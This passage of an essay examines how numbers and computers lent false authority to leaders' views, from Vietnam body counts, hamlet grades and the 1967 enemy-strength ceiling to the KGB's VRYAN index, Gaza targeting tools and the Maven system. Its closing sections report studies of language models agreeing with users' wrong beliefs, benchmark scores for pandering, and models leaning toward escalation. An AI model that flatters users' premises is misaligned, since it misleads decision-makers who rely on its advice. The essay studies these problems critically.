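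MACV did not rely on the body count alone. One of its directives listed 110 measures, according to DocsTeach, and Askonas puts the number it collected at over 180. But having so many also made it easier to find one that was going up. Daddis (2024) argues in *Reconsidering American Strategy in Vietnam* that Westmoreland cared about securing villages as well as killing soldiers, and repeatedly warned of a long war. In April 1967 Westmoreland told an Associated Press lunch that he saw no end in sight, so the body count doesn't seem to have convinced him that victory would be quick.

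A false number probably strengthened an existing opinion about South Vietnam's army. Until late 1967, MACV's count of South Vietnamese combat deaths left out soldiers who died later from their wounds. Including them raised the total for 1966 from 9,469 to 11,953. The lower figures encouraged Americans to complain that their allies weren't doing their share of the fighting, which many already believed. Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population* quotes a report by an analyst at the RAND research institute, which found that American advisers were apt to call their Vietnamese counterparts lazy. Nobody seems to have planned the undercount, and MACV itself discovered it.

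### Grading the hamlets

By the mid-1960s McNamara was much more pessimistic about the war in private than in public. In 1964 he told George Allen, a CIA analyst, that things were far worse than most of the Pentagon realised. In December 1965 President Johnson asked him whether victory was uncertain whatever the military did. McNamara said it was, and that they had been too optimistic. In 1966 he privately asked the CIA whether North Vietnam could be made to give up, and the agency answered that August that the planned measures were unlikely to do it.

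In October 1966 McNamara asked the CIA for a new way to measure progress in the countryside because the lack of reliable information frustrated him. He liked a paper system the Marines had built for the villages near their bases and wanted something similar for every hamlet in South Vietnam. According to *Computing War Narratives* (Young, 2017), he made the request on a Monday, CIA staff thought up a design on Wednesday, and he approved it on the spot on Friday.

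This became the Hamlet Evaluation System. Each month American district advisers rated their share of some 12,000 hamlets, using a questionnaire with 18 questions and up to five possible answers to each. They reported on things like whether the Viet Cong were present at different times of day, what economic activity there was, and how many households owned radios. Every hamlet received a grade:

- A: the government had more or less removed the Viet Cong and was providing services such as schools and health care.
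- B and C: the government was reasonably secure, with some Viet Cong presence and weaker services.
- D: the Viet Cong had a significant presence at night.
- E: the Viet Cong dominated at night, and government programmes achieved little even by day.
- VC: the Viet Cong were in full control.

Computers in Saigon stored the answers and produced about 90,000 pages of reports and data a month. Belcher says the designers also hoped that standard questions would filter out the advisers' prejudices about the Vietnamese. This was another attempt at mechanical objectivity, but an adviser still had to decide which answer to tick. He usually spoke little Vietnamese and depended on local officials for information, and his career and theirs would both benefit if the district seemed to be improving.

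Nobody in Washington could read 90,000 pages a month. Feichtinger (2022), in *Computing Counterinsurgency*, found that policymakers and the military took up only highly aggregated results. The simplest way to aggregate the grades is to treat A, B and C as secure and work out their share of the total. Working this out from the monthly reports in *The War in Numbers* gives two rather different pictures:

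| Month | Share of rated hamlets graded A, B or C | Share of people living in them |
|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 40% | 55% |
| January 1968 | 45% | 62% |
| May 1968 | 40% | 56% |
| January 1969 | 60% | 70% |
| January 1970 | 81% | 90% (includes cities) |

The population figure is higher partly because safer hamlets were bigger, and they were bigger partly because American and South Vietnamese bombing and shelling had driven people out of Viet Cong areas. A family that fled to a government town raised the percentage even if it now hated the government. The reports could also miss hamlets under full Viet Cong control, because South Vietnam's government sometimes left them off its list. Even in January 1970, less than 4 per cent of hamlets had earned an A.

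*The War in Numbers* judges the hamlet grades more realistic than either the body count or MACV's figures for enemy strength. For one thing, the grades fell after Tet, which wouldn't have happened if everybody had simply reported good news.

In 1967 Robert Komer, who ran the American effort to win over the countryside, presented the system to reporters and praised what its computers could do. McNamara had wanted better information because he doubted the official optimism, but Komer used the system partly to impress the public. Feldman and March described this symbolic use of knowledge.

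### The ceiling on the enemy army

The best evidence about figures and dissent comes from a dispute over how many enemies there were. In January 1966 MACV's order of battle, its list of enemy units and their strengths, had 79,600 regular combat troops, a fairly careful figure if somewhat low. It also had 103,573 irregulars (guerrillas and part-time village militias) and 39,175 political workers, both figures based on almost no research. MACV went on reporting exactly 39,175 political workers until the autumn of 1967. In May 1966 it raised its count of irregulars to 112,760, and it repeated that number for the next seventeen months. Allen, who had worked on the problem in Saigon in 1962, said MACV was still using his team's old "guesstimate".

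Sam Adams, a young CIA analyst, noticed that the official figures were inconsistent. He explained why years later in a CBS interview, the transcript of which the CIA has released. The Viet Cong supposedly had a force of 280,000 and were losing about 150,000 men a year as casualties and, by his count, another 100,000 as deserters. They should have been running out of soldiers. Then he saw a captured document listing 50,000 guerrillas and militia in one province, nearly half of the US command's figure for the entire country. By December 1966 he thought the Viet Cong numbered about 600,000.

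Most of his colleagues thought 600,000 was too high but agreed that MACV's figure was much too low. In April 1967, McNamara went outside the military and asked the CIA to send him its own regular estimates of enemy strength. In May, the CIA told the State Department that total enemy strength was probably around 500,000, when MACV was reporting 292,000.

Some of MACV's own intelligence officers agreed with the CIA. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who was in charge of the list, told Allen that he personally accepted 500,000 but had to keep the total within 300,000. In May his superior, General Joseph McChristian, was ready to double the figure for political workers and raise the figures for guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland stopped him because he was worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react.

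In August Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, warned Washington in a cable that counting the militias would give an enemy total of 420,000 or more. MACV had given the press a figure of about 299,000 and had been "projecting an image of success", so he expected reporters to draw a gloomy conclusion. He proposed leaving the militias out. General Phillip Davidson, who had replaced McChristian, told his officers that headquarters would not accept a total higher than the one the press already had.

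Richard Helms, now director of the CIA, needed one agreed estimate for the president. In September he sent his Vietnam adviser, George Carver, to Saigon with a team that included Adams. They found major weaknesses in MACV's evidence but made no progress. Carver cabled Helms that Westmoreland had in effect ordered his staff to keep the estimate under 300,000. Davidson accused Carver of questioning his integrity and told him to take the figures or leave them. By Allen's account, Komer told Carver over dinner that the true figure did not matter because publishing a higher one would be a public disaster.

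On 14 September Carver gave in. Adams and Komer later said that Helms had ordered him to, but Carver denied it and Helms said he didn't remember giving the order. Helms did recall telling Carver that the agencies had to agree and that he didn't care which figures they agreed on. Helms was already arguing with the military over whether the bombing of North Vietnam was working, and he may not have wanted a second dispute.

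The official total then fell for two months, as the figures in Ford and *The War in Numbers* show:

| Date (1967) | Source | Total | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | CIA | about 500,000 | everyone, including militias and political workers |
| September | MACV's monthly list | 295,840 | everyone, with low figures for irregulars and political workers |
| September | Saigon compromise | 249,000 | no militias, with 85,000 political workers listed separately |
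| October | MACV's monthly list | 235,852 | no militias or political workers |
| November | Joint intelligence estimate | 188,000–208,000 | regular forces and guerrillas |

Between September and October, MACV raised its figures for guerrillas and support troops, but its total still fell by almost 60,000 because it had stopped counting the militias and the political workers.

MACV's officers had arguments for leaving out the militias, who were part-time, hard to count and, in the officers' view, of little military use. A senior CIA official who defended the compromise called the evidence for the higher figure "spongy". An army can reasonably leave part-time villagers out of its count of the enemy if it also removes them from earlier counts, so that readers don't mistake a new definition for a victory. The November estimate did explain that its categories had changed and that the enemy's full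 strength was considerably greater, but this explanation was deep in the text, while the low numbers were at the front. Ford thinks senior readers took in the numbers.

MACV also held down its figures for North Vietnam's regular troops, whom nobody proposed to leave out, so definitions can't explain all of the low figures. It counted 55,744 of these troops in South Vietnam on 31 January 1968. Within a month it had quietly raised that figure to 77,800, and by July it admitted that the January figure should have been 93,501.

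Inside the government, the figure of 300,000 seems to have convinced very few of the people who worked on it. Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended it against Carver's team in Saigon, told Allen years later that of course he hadn't believed it. President Johnson probably wasn't fooled either, since his national security adviser had warned him that the press might seize on the earlier underestimate. CBS made a documentary about the affair in 1982, and Westmoreland sued. The historian Moïse thinks the programme was right that officers had distorted the estimates under pressure, but wrong to suggest that Johnson didn't know.

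Adams and Allen lost the argument in Saigon because they were outranked. Generals and an ambassador had decided the answer in advance, and their own director wanted an agreement. The number's scientific appearance didn't silence the two men, who knew where it came from and objected loudly. But the generals created a problem for themselves by publishing it. If MACV had told reporters only that the enemy had a large militia of unknown size, it could have revised its opinion easily. Once it had printed a total near 300,000, any honest correction would look like a defeat.

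### The progress campaign and Tet

Since the summer of 1967, the White House had been campaigning to persuade the public that the war was going well, and in November Johnson called Westmoreland home to help. Eight days after the intelligence estimate came out, Westmoreland told the National Press Club that he was "absolutely certain" the enemy was losing and that its strength was steadily declining.

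On 8 December the CIA's station in Saigon reported that captured documents called for attacks throughout South Vietnam, and that the war was probably near a turning point. Carver forwarded the report to the White House and noted that its assumptions seemed questionable. He had argued in September that the enemy was much stronger than MACV admitted, but he was now playing down a warning that the enemy was about to use that strength.

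*The War in Numbers* suggests that officials might have taken such warnings more seriously if MACV had admitted how fast the enemy's forces were growing. Ford puts more weight on the confidence that Johnson's advisers had already adopted, and on Johnson's need to show success before an election year. Other crises, such as North Korea's capture of an American ship, were also distracting them. In his January assessment, Westmoreland predicted more successes in 1968, so he may have come to believe some of his own campaign's claims. If so, the figures gained false authority indirectly, because leaders who had ordered them to reassure other people were reassured themselves. The records fit that reading, but they fit simple overconfidence about as well.

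Carver kept defending the compromise, arguing that the communists' failure to follow up the Tet attacks showed they had never had half a million men. They did suffer terrible losses, and Moïse considers Tet an American military victory. But the fighting continued after the first attacks failed. From 29 January to 22 June 1968, it killed an average of 403 Americans a week, with no quiet weeks. An enemy as weak as the November estimate described would have struggled to sustain that.

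The shock at home was worse because the government had spent months telling people that the enemy was weakening. In October the American ambassador in Saigon had warned the White House that a leak of the higher figures would be "devastating". The figures did leak, and on 19 March 1968 the New York Times reported that the government had underestimated the enemy before Tet. The article was by Neil Sheehan, the reporter to whom McNamara had praised his quantitative measures six years earlier.

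## Did passing figures through a computer give them more authority?

The body counts and troop estimates of the Vietnam War didn't need a computer. The Hamlet Evaluation System ran on computers, but it also used questionnaires, letter grades and percentages, so people who trusted it may have trusted those without thinking about the computer.

To test whether the computer itself added authority, somebody would have to give leaders the same figure twice, once from a computer and once from a roomful of clerks. Logg and colleagues did something like this in the laboratory, and found that people moved further towards the same advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. There is no such comparison in the historical record. The nearest substitute is to take episodes in which the computer itself supposedly impressed people, and ask what would have changed if clerks had produced the same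 figures.

### The computer that won the war in 1964

In the story, officials of the new Nixon administration entered everything they could measure about the United States and North Vietnam into a Pentagon computer in 1969, from population and factory output to tanks, ships and aircraft. They then asked when they would win, and the computer took only a moment to answer that they had won in 1964.

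Nextgov's *The Computer That Predicted the U.S. Would Win the Vietnam War* finds the best-known version of the story in a study of American strategy by Harry Summers, an Army officer. Summers presented it as a "bitter little story" that people told in the closing days of the war, not as fact, and used it to argue that war involves more than anyone can measure. The Friday Times' *Lessons Of Vietnam* (2022) retells it, also crediting Summers and using the word "bitter".

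The military historian James Willbanks tells the story differently in Ken Burns and Lynn Novick's television history of the war, setting it in 1967, under President Johnson. In his version, the computer fills the Pentagon basement and runs all weekend, and on Monday morning the officials find a single card with the answer that they won in 1965. Willbanks calls the story apocryphal. The date and the answer change from teller to teller, as details do in jokes, whereas a real printout would have had one of each.

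The nearest thing to a real event appears in an unsigned item that Nextgov found on the front page of the Wall Street Journal for 27 October 1967. American strategists wanted a "victory index", a single statistic that would combine enemy infiltration, casualties, recruiting, pacified hamlets and cleared roads. Senior intelligence officials had met in secret and failed to work one out, and their superiors had told them to keep trying. Nextgov's article suggests that some trial version could have shown that the war was already won. That is possible, but according to the newspaper item, the officials had no index to run.

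The joke is better evidence of what its tellers thought. They were laughing at a computer that had failed to register that the war was still going on, so they were not in awe of computers, though they probably thought their superiors were. Richard Goodwin, who wrote speeches for Kennedy and Johnson, seriously accused officials of the same thing. He said that nobody made a serious effort to explore the crucial questions, such as what North Vietnam intended and whom the peasants supported, because they could not be reduced to calculations. But his criticism was not only about computers, since he described officials as "intoxicated by charts and computers", and charts can be drawn by hand.

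The joke wouldn't work with clerks in place of the computer, because a clerk in 1969 would have known from the newspapers how the war was going. The victory index is a more useful comparison. Clerks with pencils could have combined its five numbers once somebody had told them how many cleared roads were worth one pacified hamlet. The officials needed that weighting, and a computer couldn't have calculated it for them. Nobody is known to have shown Johnson either a computerised index or a handwritten one, so there is no way to know whether the computerised version would have impressed him more.

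### The secret bombing of Cambodia

In 1969 and 1970 American B-52 bombers secretly attacked Cambodia, whose neutrality the United States recognised. American Heritage's *Not Frivolous, Mr. Chairman* counts 3,695 of these attacks in the fourteen months before American ground troops openly invaded. President Nixon repeatedly insisted that the United States had not intervened there before the invasion.

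People planned this bombing campaign by ordinary means. Hersh (1983), in *Cambodia*, recounts that in the first weeks of Nixon's administration, his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ordered a briefing on ways to bomb in the Vietnam War. Colonel Ray Sitton, known in the Pentagon as "Mr. B-52", wrote a list of options on a board eight or nine feet wide.

The false data entered the reporting system near the bottom. Major Hal Knight, a retired officer who had supervised radar crews in South Vietnam, described his part in this to the Senate Armed Services Committee in July 1973. American Heritage reports that he had helped falsify the flight records of at least two dozen missions to disguise where the bombs had fallen. The VVA Veteran's chronology, *Fifty Years Ago*, says he testified to widespread falsification. Once a crew had filed a false location, every later summary would repeat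 it, whether a computer or a typist prepared it.

The committee held hearings from 16 July to 9 August, according to the *Vietnam War Bibliography*. The Pentagon acknowledged that Nixon and his Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, had authorised the raids, and the committee established that the records were false. *This Day In History* recounts that Laird and Kissinger denied knowing about the falsification. Laird kept up his denial for three weeks. Then the committee released a top-secret memorandum from November 1969 in which General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended sending 41 B-52s against targets in Cambodia. Laird had initialled it, and Time's *More Revelations on Bombing* concludes that he had approved the false reporting.

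Nixon and Laird had authorised the bombing of Cambodia, so records that hid it can't have fooled them. If the records fooled anyone, it was officials and members of Congress who had access to the ordinary reports but didn't know about the bombing. Those records were deliberately falsified, whereas the Post Office's Horizon accounts were wrong because of faults in the software.

Knight's testimony is strong evidence that officers falsified records, but not that anybody believed those records because a computer had handled them. If clerks had copied the same false locations into a ledger, a reader who didn't know the secret would have had no more reason to doubt them. A computer may have made it easier to keep the deception consistent across thousands of entries, or a printout may have looked more official than a ledger. But showing that the computer made the records more convincing would require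 testimony from a deceived reader about why he believed them.

### Weizenbaum's warning

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the Cambodia records as an example in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, published three years after the hearings. He already had reason to worry about how people treat computers. Between 1964 and 1966 he had written ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist in typed conversations, and people had formed strong emotional ties to it.

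The magazine *Computers and People* (1976) reprinted his preface, which gives the book's two main arguments: people differ from machines, and nobody should give certain tasks to a computer even if it could do them. A more accurate program would therefore not have answered his objection, just as better maps would not answer an objection to letting a computer judge whether to bomb a village.

Weizenbaum also thought that computers made decision-makers stop feeling responsible for what the computers decided. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) summarises this argument. Losing a sense of responsibility is different from false authority. A general might doubt a computer's list of targets and still approve it because he feels that the decision is no longer his. In the experiments by Ozer and colleagues, the public still blamed a judge who had followed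 an algorithm, but the experiments don't show how responsible the judge would have felt.

Cambodia is an awkward example of this because neither Knight nor Laird had handed the decision to a machine. Knight knowingly falsified the records, and Laird initialed the memorandum.

Weizenbaum's preface also makes it harder to blame the computer alone. He wrote that people had begun remaking the world in the computer's image long before electronic computers existed. If he was right, clerks following fixed rules could do much of the same harm, and Porter's Army engineers, with their benefit-cost ratios, would be an early example.

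One of the better reasons for thinking that a computer differs from clerks comes from another MIT author. In the master's thesis *Knowledge Without Wisdom*, Rosenberg (1980) argued that large computer systems become incomprehensible, and that this is closely connected with the need to trust them. An official who doubts a clerk's total can ask how he got it. If nobody understands the whole of a program, the official has to trust its output or do without it.

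### The KGB's index of Soviet power

In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, built the kind of index that American officials had failed to design in 1967. The most detailed official account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group that reviewed intelligence for the American president. The government kept the review top secret until 2015, when it released a censored version. The Board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials to find out whether Soviet leaders in the early 1980s really feared a surprise nuclear attack.

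It concluded that they had. A later CIA study (1997) also judged that the fear was closer to genuine than to propaganda. Historians still disagree about how dangerous the autumn of 1983 was, when NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes some who rank that period just behind the Cuban missile crisis and others who find it much less dramatic.

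The KGB began using its program, called VRYAN from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", in 1979. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, it held 40,000 weighted elements, chosen from the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee sent secret figures on the budget, labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The program reduced all this to one number for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. The Politburo, the small committee that ruled the country, reportedly received a monthly report.

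| Soviet score (United States = 100) | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The calculated score by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

The Board never learned what the individual elements were or what weights they had, and the weights could decide the result. For example, an invented index might have only two parts, with Soviet steel production at 90 per cent of the American level and Soviet computing at 20 per cent. If steel counts for 80 per cent of the index, the score is 76 (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20), comfortably above the desirable margin. If steel counts for 30 per cent, the same figures give a score of 41 (0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 20), almost at the critical threshold.

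The score could also fall while Soviet power grew. If it started at 45, and Soviet power rose by 5 per cent in a year while American power rose by 10 per cent, it would fall to about 43.

The score became a warning of war because KGB analysts also assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The program measured superiority but could not test that assumption. A country with a much smaller economy can still deter an attack if enough of its missiles would survive to strike back, so a score of 45 was by itself little evidence of whether anyone in Washington wanted a war.

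The fear did have some basis, though, and a Soviet general could have had it without a computer. When American intelligence ran its own simulations of a surprise attack, Soviet forces could afterwards deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives.

### Did the index feed the fear?

In the late 1970s, around the time the program came into use, Soviet leaders were complaining that American policy had turned hostile. In October 1980 Soviet military intelligence, a separate service from the KGB, wrote a paper for its chief that interpreted a directive by President Carter as preparation for a sudden nuclear strike. Later that year Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, said in a secret speech that the Communist Party had instructed its intelligence services not to overlook the possibility of an American missile attack.

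The order of events in 1981 makes it more plausible that the computer had some influence. Early that year the KGB used the program to prepare an estimate of world trends, which concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. In May Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a major conference of the service that the new American administration was actively preparing for war, and he made intelligence about a nuclear attack its top priority. The estimate may have helped persuade him, but the new American president had also announced a large military build-up, and a group of technocrats had reportedly convinced Andropov that the Soviet Union would keep falling behind in economic power and science.

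At first, some people in the KGB hoped that technical progress would bring the Soviet Union closer to the United States, but the index's scores for Soviet strength disappointed them. Because of the premise they already held, the poor scores also looked like confirmation that an attack was becoming more likely.

The later dates suggest that the index wasn't the main cause of the fear in Moscow. The score had fallen to 45 by 1984, but the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board dates the return of reason there to the autumn of that year. An index built on factors such as natural resources and the labour force is unlikely to have recovered in a few months. If the fear eased while the score stayed low, something else was probably causing it. The monthly scores, which aren't public, would settle the question.

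The Board suspected that the computer had made the assessments more credible. Almost all the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, and the Board thought that a model presented as scientific, which could put a number on a confusing balance of power, may have seemed highly credible to them. This explanation is an example of the machine heuristic, and it comes from people who had seen secret evidence. But it is a guess about what engineers find persuasive, and the Board admits elsewhere that the extent to which VRYAN was driving the Politburo's thinking is "not clear".

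It is also unclear what the leaders did with the threshold. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell them that nobody could guarantee the country's security. One sentence in the review refers to a pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of that point, but censors have blacked out the start of the sentence, so readers can't tell who made the claim or how firmly. The Board found no evidence that the program was connected to military plans or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on its scores.

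Clerks could perhaps have produced the same index by hand. If the program only multiplied each element by its weight and added up the results, each of the 200 employees who entered the data would have had 200 multiplications to do per month. The Board describes the software as complex, so it may have done more. A Politburo member couldn't have checked 40,000 weights whether they were in a computer or a stack of ledgers, so Rosenberg's point about incomprehensible systems applies to both.

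The KGB told the Politburo in the late 1970s that it couldn't assess the balance of power without such a model, and the Politburo approved the idea. This is the best evidence that the computer mattered, because the leaders accepted that they needed it before it had given them any scores. It is much weaker evidence that they later believed a score of 45 more readily than they would have if Andropov's economists had given them the same number.

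American intelligence made the opposite mistake at about the same time. Two formal estimates, in May and August 1984, stated that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict with the United States. In between, the official responsible for warning wrote a memorandum summarising much of the contrary evidence, which the director of the CIA sent to the president. The August estimate still repeated the May judgement in almost the same words. The Board criticised the analysts for explaining away the facts that didn't fit and settling on one strong conclusion, and didn't blame a computer for their confidence.

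## How can a leader's own view come back as a machine's finding, and how much should it count?

The KGB's analysts assumed that an American lead would mean an attack, so their index's low scores looked like a warning of war without anyone having to fake them. A leader's view can also get into an AI system's output without any dishonesty, often through the wording of the request.

The minister's office asked for an assessment of the evidence that the neighbour's exercise is cover for an invasion. An honest human analyst would probably answer with the evidence for an invasion, and every line could be true. If the office had asked what the four brigades were doing at the border, the assessment would have been more likely to mention the missing field hospitals.

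People do the same with search engines. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite research by Leung and Urminsky on people who search for something like "caffeine health risks" when "caffeine health effects" would bring up both sides. These searchers don't recognise the slant or correct for it. Unlike a search engine, which can only return pages that somebody has already written, a language model writes a new page to fit the request.

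### Choosing the data

People also choose which data the system analyses. If the minister's staff load satellite images of the border roads but leave out the neighbour's medical depots, the output will show many tanks but not that the hospitals haven't moved.

Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, which the NZ Herald reprinted, describes how one such approximation worked. A soldier's unit had to estimate how many civilians were still in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The analysts used a simple formula:

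occupancy = people in the district now ÷ people thought to live there

They got the first number by counting the mobile phones connected to a nearby mast. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light, and the building could be referred to a commander, who decided whether to bomb it. The soldier was stunned by how crude this was. The count missed anyone whose phone was off or flat, and children who had no phone. He thought phoning people would have been more accurate, but much slower.

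Suppose 1,000 people normally live in a district and 240 phones are connected there. The formula puts occupancy at 24 per cent, so the light is green. If another 160 people are sheltering there without a working phone, the true figure is 40 per cent. A commander who already believed that the civilians had left would see his belief confirmed, because the formula had counted everyone without a working phone as gone.

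### Setting the bar

The 25 per cent in that formula is a threshold, the score at which a system reports a match or gives approval. Changing the threshold can change the finding even when the data and the program stay the same. A program might score 100,000 men, of whom 5,000 are fighters. With a threshold of 90 out of 100, it would flag 3,000 fighters and 300 other men, so about 91 per cent of those flagged would be fighters. With a threshold of 70, it would flag 4,500 fighters and 4,500 other men, so only half would be. A general who already thinks the enemy is everywhere can ask for the lower threshold and get a list of 9,000 names that seems to confirm it.

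Something like this seems to have happened with Lavender, an Israeli program that +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) first made public. The article relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked 37,000 people. One senior officer, B., said the total changed constantly because it depended on whom the army counted as a Hamas operative. His superiors were shouting for more targets, and on days when nobody scored high enough, the army lowered the threshold for attack. When the definition was broad, the program began marking police officers and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that its examples of Hamas operatives had also included civil defence workers, so the choice of data also broadened the range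 of people it marked.

According to +972 Magazine, the army approved wide use of the lists about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff checked several hundred names by hand and found 90 per cent of them correctly linked to Hamas. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. A lower threshold than the one used for the check would probably have increased the share of mistakes.

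Accounts differ on how carefully officers checked the names. The magazine's sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each one, just long enough to make sure the target was a man. The IDF, Israel's military, told the Guardian that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must check every target independently. The Washington Post's sources, in the NZ Herald reprint, said checks took from three minutes to five hours. But they also said that the army had cut the human intelligence it required to back up a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one, and that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people with no corroboration.

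Citing the Post, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted. The Post's reporting supports the second claim better than the first, since one of its sources also described times when the only check was whether the target was male.

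According to both the footnote and B., people chose the error rate, though the process sounds much more reckless in B.'s account. The list of 37,000 therefore partly reflected how many mistakes commanders would tolerate. Anyone who took it as the machine's discovery of 37,000 militants would have been mistaking the commanders' own policy for a fact about Gaza.

B. knew that the threshold changed, but he still trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." He is only one officer, but he saw the machine as objective despite having good reason to doubt it. Senior commanders may not have shared this reaction. According to the NZ Herald reprint, their intelligence reports didn't show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source, so they couldn't have given a finding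 more or less weight because it came from a machine.

### Choosing targets and choosing war

Lavender helped to choose targets in a war that Israel's leaders had already decided to fight. The American Maven Smart System is also used after leaders have decided to fight. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) recounts that it began in 2017 as an experiment to help analysts review drone footage, and grew into a system that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence on enemy troops. When it detects a threat, it assesses which weapons are available and presents a commander with options.

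The United States used Maven heavily in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, adds that the system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. RTÉ reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

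None of these accounts describes Maven advising anyone on whether to attack Iran, so there is no public sign that it lent false authority to that decision, whatever its effect on the choice of targets. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, call this the difference between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war-room. They think AI already affects decisions to go to war indirectly, because intelligence agencies use it to collect and analyse information. They expect leaders to start consulting it directly very soon, and mention reported tests of systems for predicting an adversary's attacks. The minister with her three pages is therefore an example of what experts expect, and nobody has reported a real minister doing the same.

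Maven could have affected how leaders thought the war was going. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 13,000 targets had been struck by the end of the first month. Nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that these systems don't address whether more strikes bring victory, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with winning. If he is right, leaders took the target count as a measure of progress, as their predecessors took the body count in Vietnam. But he was judging from outside, and the kind of private papers that settled such questions about Vietnam aren't yet open for Iran.

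### Asking again

Maven's users can also ask it questions in ordinary language. In the spring of 2026 this part of the system ran on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, though the Pentagon was preparing to replace it after a dispute over how the military could use it. It is very easy to ask a language model the same question again. These models usually generate their words partly at random, so the same request can produce 60 per cent on the first run and 85 on the fourth.

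An aide may rerun the minister's request in good faith. He knows what she thinks, so the first answer may look odd to him, and he tidies up the wording and tries again until the answer looks sensible. John McCone did much the same with his analysts in 1963, when he sent back their gloomy estimate on Vietnam and got a more hopeful one. But the analysts knew what had happened to their draft and could complain. Only the aide knows about the earlier runs, and he may not think they are worth mentioning.

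### A model inclined to agree

The aide may not need a second run if the model picks up the minister's view from the first request. In 2025 tests by Wang and colleagues, cited by Batista and Griffiths, models from seven families agreed with a user's wrong belief 64 per cent of the time on average, after only a statement such as "I believe the answer is X".

Newer models vary a lot. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, tested 18 of them on 349 factual claims, such as whether daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious and depressed. They had other models write 32 requests about each claim, some sounding doubtful and some convinced, and screened out any that contained new evidence. Two AI judges then estimated how likely the claim would seem to someone who had written each request, and how likely it would seem to someone who had written each answer. For each claim,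 the researchers fitted a line:

log-odds of the answer = a + b × log-odds of the request

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. On a logarithmic scale of odds, a move from 95 to 99 per cent is larger than a move from 50 to 55. The Pander Score is 100 times the average b, so a model that ignores the user's opinion scores 0, and one whose answers move a fifth as far as the user's opinion scores 20.

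The researchers scored ordinary questions and instructions separately. They kept only instructions where getting the facts right clearly mattered. In one example, a doctor writes that a patient's symptoms clearly show no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge.

| Model (August 2026) | Score on questions | Score on instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 16 | 65 |
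| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 19 |

To see what the scores mean, suppose a model's answer sounds 40 per cent sure when the request sounds 20 per cent sure. If the request sounds 80 per cent sure instead, the answer will sound about 41 per cent sure from a model with a score of 1, 53 per cent sure from one with a score of 19, and 82 per cent sure from one with a score of 70.

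All 18 models deferred more when they had a task to carry out than when they had a question to answer. That is a problem for the minister, because her office gave the system a task that assumed the invasion instead of asking whether an attack was coming. The better models did such tasks without accepting the premise. When one instruction contained an exaggerated health statistic, Claude Fable 5 produced the sign that the user wanted and corrected the number on it.

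The rankings are more reliable than the scores. One of the two judges, used alone, scored every model 6 to 34 points higher on instructions than the other did. The tests covered only single exchanges in English. A model could also score 0 by disregarding useful information from anyone. The tests used the models as sold, but a defence ministry may modify its own.

A model's advice can also match a leader's view without the model having picked up that view from her. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, CSIS's test of language models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios, found that some widely used models leaned towards escalating a crisis much more than others. All of them were more likely to recommend escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China, though they also strongly favoured cooperation in general. The test seems to date from early 2025, so current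 models may behave differently. But if a model recommends escalation to most Western leaders in most crises, its advice will match a hawkish president's view even when escalation is a terrible idea.

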